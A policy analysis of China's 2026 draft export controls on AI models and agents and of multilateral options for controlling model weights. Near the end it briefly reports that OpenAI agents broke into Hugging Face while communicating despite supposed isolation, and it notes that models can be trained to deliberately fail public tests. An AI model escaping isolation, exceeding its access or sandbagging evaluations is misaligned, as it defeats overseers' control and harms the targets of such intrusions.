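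Companies must submit information under the announcement, which sets out no grounds for refusal. As worded, it would allow a company to register an export that the draft would prohibit and then go ahead, although few companies would want to test this. The end of the comment period did not by itself change this. Until the ministries put a final catalogue into force, the draft's thresholds determine who has to register, and the new license requirements and bans do not apply.

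Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, almost three weeks after the duty began. The model has the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base as Kimi K3, so it is well above one of the draft's thresholds.

### The tests for restricted models

The core technology of a large model would need an export license if the model met any one of three tests, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews:

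- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world

The compute figure matches the one BIS used in the AI diffusion rule, so the two governments would have a common number if they ever tried to align their controls. The US rule has no equivalent to the parameter test.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any token, on 30 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, training takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, far below the compute threshold. Unless the model ranks in the top ten, it would be controlled only under the parameter test. Chinese developers short of chips commonly favor mixture-of-experts designs like this one, with few active parameters, so the compute test probably covers few Chinese models.

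The parameter test is easy to apply, since anyone who has the file can count the parameters. But a developer could easily avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion, and would probably lose very little quality.

The ranking test is harder to predict, because a developer cannot be sure where a model will rank until others have tested it, and its position depends on which ranking the officials use. A model also stops meeting the test once ten newer models have overtaken it, even though it is as good at hacking as before.

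Rong works out where several Chinese models stand. The table adds GLM-5.3.

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | None on weights already public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | None on weights already public |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Ranking, if any | None on weights already public |
| ERNIE 5.0, from Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Restricted, because the weights are closed |

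None of the tests measures hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3 but did much better on ExploitBench. A license requirement based on size would therefore have covered Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits.

The draft also restricts exports based on a model's training data. China's data security law has two grades for the most sensitive information, "core data" and the lower grade "important data". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could not export models trained on core data and would need a license for models trained on important data, whatever their size. This makes sense as a way to protect the data, since a model can sometimes reproduce what it was trained on, but it has little to do with cyberattacks.

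### Thresholds for agents

The thresholds for AI agents come closer to measuring what an attacker needs, because hacking a network takes many steps and tools. According to Rong, an agent technology would need a license if it met any of these conditions:

| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and completes 90% of the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent takes, with 85% consistency |
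| Tool use | Handles at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

The planning threshold is lower than it may seem. If an agent completes each step with 90 percent probability, the steps are independent and it cannot retry, its chance of finishing a 20-step task is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

It would finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network only about 3 percent of the time. Real agents would do better because they can retry, but an agent could still meet the threshold without being dangerous at hacking. An office assistant that books travel and files expenses through 200 different programs could also need a license.

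The draft would ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work. The ban seems to protect China's own systems, since a foreign buyer who could study such an agent might learn how to defeat it.

### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

Two of the AI entries address hacking directly. CCTV News quotes the ministry's names for them:

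- "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", which would be prohibited
- "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology", which would be restricted

Mutation means rewriting malware so that antivirus programs no longer recognize it. The ministry said that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and that it could endanger everyone if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it.

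The distinction between the two entries is sensible, because defenders need to find flaws at least as much as attackers do but have less use for new malware. But security companies write malicious code to test their customers' defenses, and under a complete ban they could not apply for a license.

In the US, BIS excludes scanners that find a vulnerability without exploiting it from its controls on hacking tools, whereas the Chinese draft restricts AI technology for finding vulnerabilities. China would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code. BIS requires licenses for tools that generate intrusion software, with a broad exception for private customers.

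The ministry's wording of the prohibited entry varies slightly. At one point in CCTV News, the spokesperson describes AI "autonomously" driving the generation of malicious code, but *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the same passage without that word. If the final entry covered only autonomous generation, the ban might not apply to a tool that needs a person to approve each step.

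It is less clear whether either entry could cover a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can both find flaws and write exploits. If officials counted every such model as malicious code technology, Chinese companies could not lawfully export their best models once the ban took effect, and the separate thresholds for large models would have little purpose. The release of K3.1 Pro, which has strong hacking abilities, also suggests officials were not reading the entries this broadly. The entries therefore probably cover purpose-built systems and the methods behind them.

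The ministry also said that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. This exclusion is easy to apply to solar panels, but a company that sells a finished hacking agent is arguably selling both a product and the technology. Export controls also do not stop anyone in China from using these tools against foreign networks. The group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state, would not have needed an export license for its framework if it ran it itself.

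### API access and open release

For large models, the ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a model over the internet does not receive the technology, so the controls do not cover API access. The US order of June 2026 took the opposite approach with Anthropic's models.

Here is how the draft would treat a model that meets one of the three tests, based on the ministry's answers in CCTV News:

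| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic license |
| Installs the model in a foreign customer's data center | Ordinary license |

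The ministry grants automatic licenses without a full review, and it said companies would essentially be able to export as soon as they filed. Weights that are already public need no license.

Under the draft, a developer would need an ordinary license to install a model for one foreign hospital but would get an automatic license to give the same weights to everybody, including hacking groups. This is odd from a cybersecurity perspective. The AI diffusion rule had a similar gap.

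Commentators disagree about how much the license for open release matters. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) emphasizes that past releases are exempt and future ones can get automatic approval. Rong also expects no real restriction on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of models but "is making clear that it can".

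Both readings fit the draft. A new model is not public until someone publishes it, so the exemption for public technology cannot cover its first release. The developer would have to file with the ministry before releasing it, and officials could later make the license harder to get without creating a new system. For the first time, a government would have a routine checkpoint before the strongest open models came out. If it used that checkpoint to keep them closed, foreign attackers could no longer count on getting an equivalent of the best closed models within a few months.

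It is also uncertain whether automatic licensing extends to prohibited technology. The ministry promised it for open-sourcing AI technology in general, but banned technology normally cannot be licensed. The ministry would therefore probably refuse a license to a developer who wanted to publish a malware generator.

The first reported registrations support the milder reading. On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. The account had reason to reassure foreign customers, and its post does not make clear which models the companies had registered.

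The post treats registration as a source of permission, although the announcement describes it as a way to collect information. The post also indicates that officials expected companies to register open releases, probably because an open-source license lets people abroad use Chinese technology.

### Why China acted

The ministry presented the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Its first reason for adding AI technologies was the danger of misuse. The two cyber entries fit that reason well, and the ministry's explanation of how attackers might use malicious code tools was more specific than anything BIS wrote about cyberattacks in 2025. But the danger of hacking does not explain the rest of the draft, which also lists solar panel production. Officials who mainly wanted to keep cyber capability from attackers would have tested models for it and looked most closely at open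 release.

The aim of keeping valuable technology under Chinese control explains the draft better than the aim of limiting offensive cyber capability. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies. The draft covers designs for advanced AI chips as well as models, and the registration duty focuses on sales, licensing and changes of control.

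The case of Manus, an AI agent company, probably influenced the design. Rong recounts that Manus moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in mid-2025, and that Meta agreed in December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. The new duty would require a company in that position to register before a foreign buyer took control of its technology in China, giving officials earlier notice.

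The evidence that China is using the draft to bargain with Washington is more circumstantial. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to competition with the United States. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security* (2026) notes that it came as the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. There is also a precedent from August 2020, when China added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The change gave Beijing a say in the sale.

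The timing alone proves little, because the ministry had been consulting companies since at least early July. But officials can tighten the control later, which makes it useful in negotiations whether or not they designed it for that purpose. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects, so it evidently sees access to Chinese technology as something it can offer friendly governments.

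## Whether weight controls could be made multilateral

A state that acts alone to control weights can restrict only developers under its jurisdiction. The United States could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and even a strict version of China's October draft would not stop an American company from publishing an equally strong model. An agreement among the states whose companies build the best models could cover developers in both countries. No such agreement existed in early December 2026, and no government seems to have formally proposed one, although related ideas have had support in several countries.

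### The case for a shared line

Frontier models have few suppliers. According to Just Security, most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build them from scratch. The strongest models of 2026 came from American and Chinese companies, so controls by two governments could cover most of the models an attacker would want. Supplier states have coordinated export controls before. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the four existing export control regimes as groups of supplier states that agree on what to control and when to refuse a sale. The oldest, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, dates from 1975.

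The United States and China have also both written export measures that cover model weights, using the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. But BIS removed its entry for weights about five weeks after China published its draft, and China had not yet put the draft's license requirements into force. Neither government was enforcing a licensing threshold for weights in early December.

A shared line would also ease the fear that restraint only helps a rival. An essay in Lawfare names this fear as one of two assumptions behind US AI policy, and rejects both. The fear may be exaggerated for AI regulation in general, but it fits the publication of weights fairly well. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Amazon's Ergo matched the best closed models of about June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched those of about September 1. From these dates one can estimate what each country would have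 achieved by keeping its models closed:

| Who withholds weights | Best open model left matches closed models from |
|---|---|
| Nobody | September 1 |
| The United States alone | September 1 |
| China alone | June 9 |
| Both | An earlier date, depending on other countries' models |

A US restriction alone would have gained no time, and a Chinese restriction alone would have gained about 12 weeks. These estimates are rough because they don't account for what open developers learn from one another and are based on general ability rather than hacking ability. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes a similar point about the June order on Anthropic's models, which was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

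The number of suppliers at any fixed level of ability will not stay small, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. An agreement would have to focus on the newest models and accept that older abilities will spread.

### A Wassenaar listing

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists already cover hacking tools and have influence beyond its 42 members. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from late 2024, notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have similar controls. The paper also mentions efforts to bring highly advanced AI applications into the framework.

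The more detailed proposals do not cover frontier weights. SIPRI suggests adding specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU control lists. It warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

Any new entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists needs the consent of all 42 members, who hold one plenary meeting a year. According to CSIS, adding a technology can take up to three years. If AI hacking ability kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of task a model can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years. A threshold that negotiators chose at the start would probably be useless by the time the entry was added.

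Russia can block a listing under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since relations with the West worsened, it has obstructed updates to the lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to create one would need Russia's vote. SIPRI reports that the export control regimes still managed incremental updates in 2025, but a control on frontier weights would be a much larger step and would be aimed partly at Russia.

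China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It had never applied to join, according to a diplomatic source in Vienna cited in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). Admission requires consensus, and the United States and Japan might oppose China's entry.

Even if a multilateral export control regime listed model weights, each member would still make its own licensing decisions, and most open weights would remain exempt. The main benefit would be a common definition of a controlled model, which states could use in other agreements.

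### Matching controls among allies

Between February and October 2024, like-minded governments including France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands got around Russia's veto by imposing their own controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In September, BIS added a license exception for countries with controls equivalent to its own. The exception covered 24 technologies, and 11 countries qualified for at least some of them.

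Under a multilateral control on weights, each participating state would put the same models on its own control list and require a license to transfer them anywhere except to other participating states. A French company that wanted to send a covered model to Brazil would then apply to the French government. Under the AI diffusion rule, it would often have had to apply to the US government.

Several proposals call for countries to coordinate their export controls. CSIS suggests small regimes built around the G7 and other important technology suppliers, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that the United States and its partners combine compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask of models and checks on who can access frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that circumvention tends to happen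 in the gaps between national regimes. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have called for a formal successor to CoCom, the Western export control group of the Cold War, aimed at Russia, China and other authoritarian states.

CoCom began in 1949 and disbanded in 1994. It was an informal agreement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno identify the conditions that helped it hold together, and most of them are weaker today:

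| Condition | CoCom | Allied control on weights aimed at China |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the technology | Mostly the members | The members and the target |
| Shared threat | Members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union | Strongest in the United States, weaker in Europe |
| Trade with the target | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
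| Coordination | Regular meetings, with decisions applying to all members at once | No standing body |

The first row matters most for weights. CoCom's members denied the Soviet Union things it could not make as well itself, whereas Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. An allied control could keep the best closed weights out of China, but their owners already had commercial reasons to do that.

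CoCom had serious trouble even under good conditions. Members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s détente. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but sold them after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. One member's cheating gave another a reason to cheat. With model weights, a single defection could undo the whole control because the buyer can copy the file.

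American pressure also caused resentment. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to foreign companies working with the Soviet Union, and European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions. Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against a formal new CoCom, which would make countries choose between the United States and a major trading partner. It is less confrontational for each country to adopt matching controls of its own, though allies must still give up some business with China.

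The allies' demands in 2026 were mainly about access. AI CERTs' *G7 Shapes Frontier AI Policy Amid Access Debate* says negotiators at the Évian summit suggested a trusted-partners mechanism after the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Tech Navigator reported that the US blocked a binding multilateral agreement and preferred separate talks. Both are weak sources, but the account is plausible. Before agreeing to new restrictions, governments that had just lost access to a useful model would want assurance that it would not happen again.

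### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

Only an agreement that includes China could delay the release of the strongest open weights. President Trump and President Xi met several times in 2026 and discussed AI, but the reported results did not include weight controls.

After their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. In Shenzhen on November 19, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described that agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also said that a US technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.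 A government that relies on its lead for defense has less reason to accept a common limit.

Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

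The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States, China and Russia, has come closer to the subject. Its digital ministers met in Chengdu on July 23, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Their statement (APEC, 2026) encouraged members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) repeated the wording the next day. Neither text defines strong security assurance or makes it binding. A future negotiator could argue that such assurance should include a cyber test before release, but the statements promote open models rather than restrict them.

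An agreement between the United States and China not to publish the strongest model weights would require China to give up more, because open models bring it foreign users and influence, while the leading American companies earn their money from closed ones. China could also comply more easily. Beijing could tighten the draft's automatic license for open release, whereas Washington would need a new rule and might lose a First Amendment case over it.

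China would probably want something in return for joining, most obviously easier access to chips. That could defeat the purpose of the controls, since better chips would help China train stronger models. Lind and Mastanduno argue more generally that controls lose their security value when governments use them to bargain. They cite the US decision in August 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, reportedly in exchange for easier access to critical minerals.

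### What an agreement would have to specify

The American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026 would be poor models for a treaty on cyber capability, because both let developers publish weights. This table compares them with what an effective agreement would probably need:

| Question | US rule and Chinese draft | What an effective agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations in both; China adds tests for size and ranking | A lower compute figure to select models for testing, then a shared cyber test |
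| Open release | Exempt in the US rule; automatic license in China | At least as strict a review as for a private sale |
| API access | Outside both | Still outside, but providers watch for attacks and bulk copying |
| Fine-tuned versions | The US rule exempted modest changes to open models | A new test after substantial further training |
| Defenders | US exception for secure facilities of listed companies; ordinary license in China for installation at a foreign customer | API access by default, copies only in inspected facilities |
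| Breaches | Each government polices its own exporters | Shared records and a way to investigate suspicions |

The shared cyber test would be difficult to agree on. Each government would want to know how the other tested its models, but sharing detailed hacking tasks could reveal which weaknesses its own specialists know about. The British and American institutes could assess Kimi K3 together because they are close partners. American and Chinese testers might have to use public tasks, which developers can train their models to pass or deliberately fail.

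Fine-tuned versions need their own rule, because a test of GLM-5.2 would have missed the hacking ability that Z.AI added in GLM-5.3. No agreement could require a new test from someone who alters a published model in secret. The test before publication would therefore have to include adversarial fine-tuning.

A delay on open release would be easier to accept than a ban. The two governments could agree that nobody publishes a model until a set time after a closed model of similar hacking ability comes out. If that period were 12 months, with 120 days set aside for repairs as under Project Zero's deadlines, defenders would have about 245 days to find flaws, compared with about 30 under the late-2026 lag between closed and open models. Developers could still publish eventually, which would soften objections from researchers and poorer countries. But hospitals and factories that cannot update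 their equipment would still be exposed when the period ended.

### Noticing a breach

Publishing a forbidden model's weights would be the most damaging breach and the easiest to detect. If a company did so, the other government would know within hours and could retaliate, but it could not get the weights back. Detection would therefore work mainly as a deterrent, and only if both sides expected the penalty to exceed the benefit.

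Private transfers are much harder to notice. SIPRI explains that export authorities rarely see intangible transfers of software and technology, so enforcement depends on investigations such as audits using digital forensics. A government can audit its own companies this way, but it would be far more intrusive for Chinese inspectors to examine an American laboratory's logs, or the reverse. A government that secretly gave a model to an ally could also delete the logs.

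A state can estimate from a company's chip purchases and electricity use whether it could have trained a model above the threshold. This estimate is of little help in tracing where the trained weights went, because a data center running a transferred model looks much like one running a lawful model. A model's owner may be able to recognize a stolen copy from its characteristic answers, but only if the thief lets outsiders use it.

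The parties to an agreement could therefore verify compliance quite well for published weights, but rather badly for secret transfers. That may be tolerable if the aim is to keep strong models from criminals, who rely mostly on models they can download or rent. It would be a serious weakness if the aim were to limit foreign intelligence services.

### Theft

An export agreement binds only governments and companies that keep to the law. CoCom's experience suggests that a lot of technology can be acquired despite such controls. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. The Pentagon calculated that the Soviet acquisition effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

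The Soviet Union still struggled to use the technology it took. Its managers had little incentive to adopt new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western factory, the technology was out of date. Lind and Mastanduno think these failures held the country back more than CoCom did. Someone who steals model weights avoids most of this difficulty, because the file works at once on suitable chips and the thief does not have to learn how the developer made it.

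The usual scale for protection against such theft comes from Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for RAND. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
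| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The fourth and fifth levels are relevant to an agreement meant to keep weights from foreign intelligence services. According to the RAND study, the fifth was not yet achievable in 2024. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, but its standard still did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company, which puts it at roughly the third level. Developers have probably improved since then. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been communicating with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.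 This suggests that the internal barriers at a leading laboratory were weaker than its staff believed, though it does not mean that an outsider could have taken the weights.

Better hacking models also make theft easier, so a laboratory that stands still becomes less secure.

The number of copies matters too. If each of *n* sites has a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, and the chances are independent, then:

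chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.95^n

If each site holding a copy of the weights independently had a 5 percent chance of losing them to theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 percent with five sites and 64 percent with 20. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but every ally, hospital or security company that receives its own copy under an exception adds to the risk for all the others. Members would therefore need a common security standard, because the agreement's effectiveness would depend largely on the least secure site.

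If countries agreed to restrict the open release of model weights, theft would become more important. Suppose an agreement delays publication from 5 months to 12. Criminals who can only download a model would have to wait seven months longer, but the agreement would not delay an intelligence service that can steal the weights in three months.

### Limiting spread and limiting use

The claim that export controls could limit offensive cyber capability needs a qualification, because a state that keeps its weights at home remains free to attack with them. Consider what would happen if every government and company obeyed an agreement perfectly:

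| Attacker | Effect of the agreement |
|---|---|
| A state with its own frontier model | None |
| A criminal using a model through an API | None; the provider's supervision decides |
| A state without such a model | Delay until it trains one, steals one or downloads an equivalent |
| A criminal group that needs its own copy | Delay until someone publishes an equivalent |

A multilateral agreement would reduce the number of actors with the best tools but would not weaken the most capable actors. Neither the espionage campaign of September 2025 nor the Hugging Face break-in involved an export of weights. Just Security adds that controls on open models do little about domestic misuse.

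Multilateral weight controls would resemble nuclear non-proliferation. Cremean traces controls on dual-use goods to the same tradition and considers that approach often impractical for commercial products that also benefit society. Disarmament treaties go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans members from possessing chemical weapons and requires them to destroy their stocks under inspection. An equivalent treaty for AI would have to restrict what governments build or how they use it. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement is closer to such a rule, but it concerns major military operations and would probably not cover espionage.

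Non-proliferation is still worthwhile if more holders mean more attacks. A criminal gang with a frontier model may be more reckless than a state that fears retaliation. But this argument depends on existing holders showing restraint, and the two states that would gain the most from an agreement also run some of the world's largest cyber operations.

### States left without the weights

Countries outside the agreement could object that the United States and China were reserving the best tools for themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same complaint. In response, it allows states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy peacefully and requires the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament. An agreement on weights that offered nothing in return would probably attract few other members.

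For most purposes, these countries can use the models through an API, and both the 2025 US rule and the Chinese draft leave API access uncontrolled. A ministry in Nairobi can check its software for flaws this way without storing the weights or buying the chips to run them.

It is a weaker answer for a government that handles secret data or cannot risk depending on a foreign supplier. Just Security expects many governments and public institutions to build on open models because they can adapt them to local languages and laws. Chatham House says unpredictable US policy gives middle powers good reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, a view the June order on Fable 5 supports.

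An agreement could address part of the objection by letting countries keep downloading models below the threshold and by installing stronger ones in secure, jointly inspected data centers on their territory. It could also guarantee API access to any country that had not broken the rules. The guarantee would have to bind governments as well as companies, because the Commerce Department, not Anthropic, decided to cut foreigners off.
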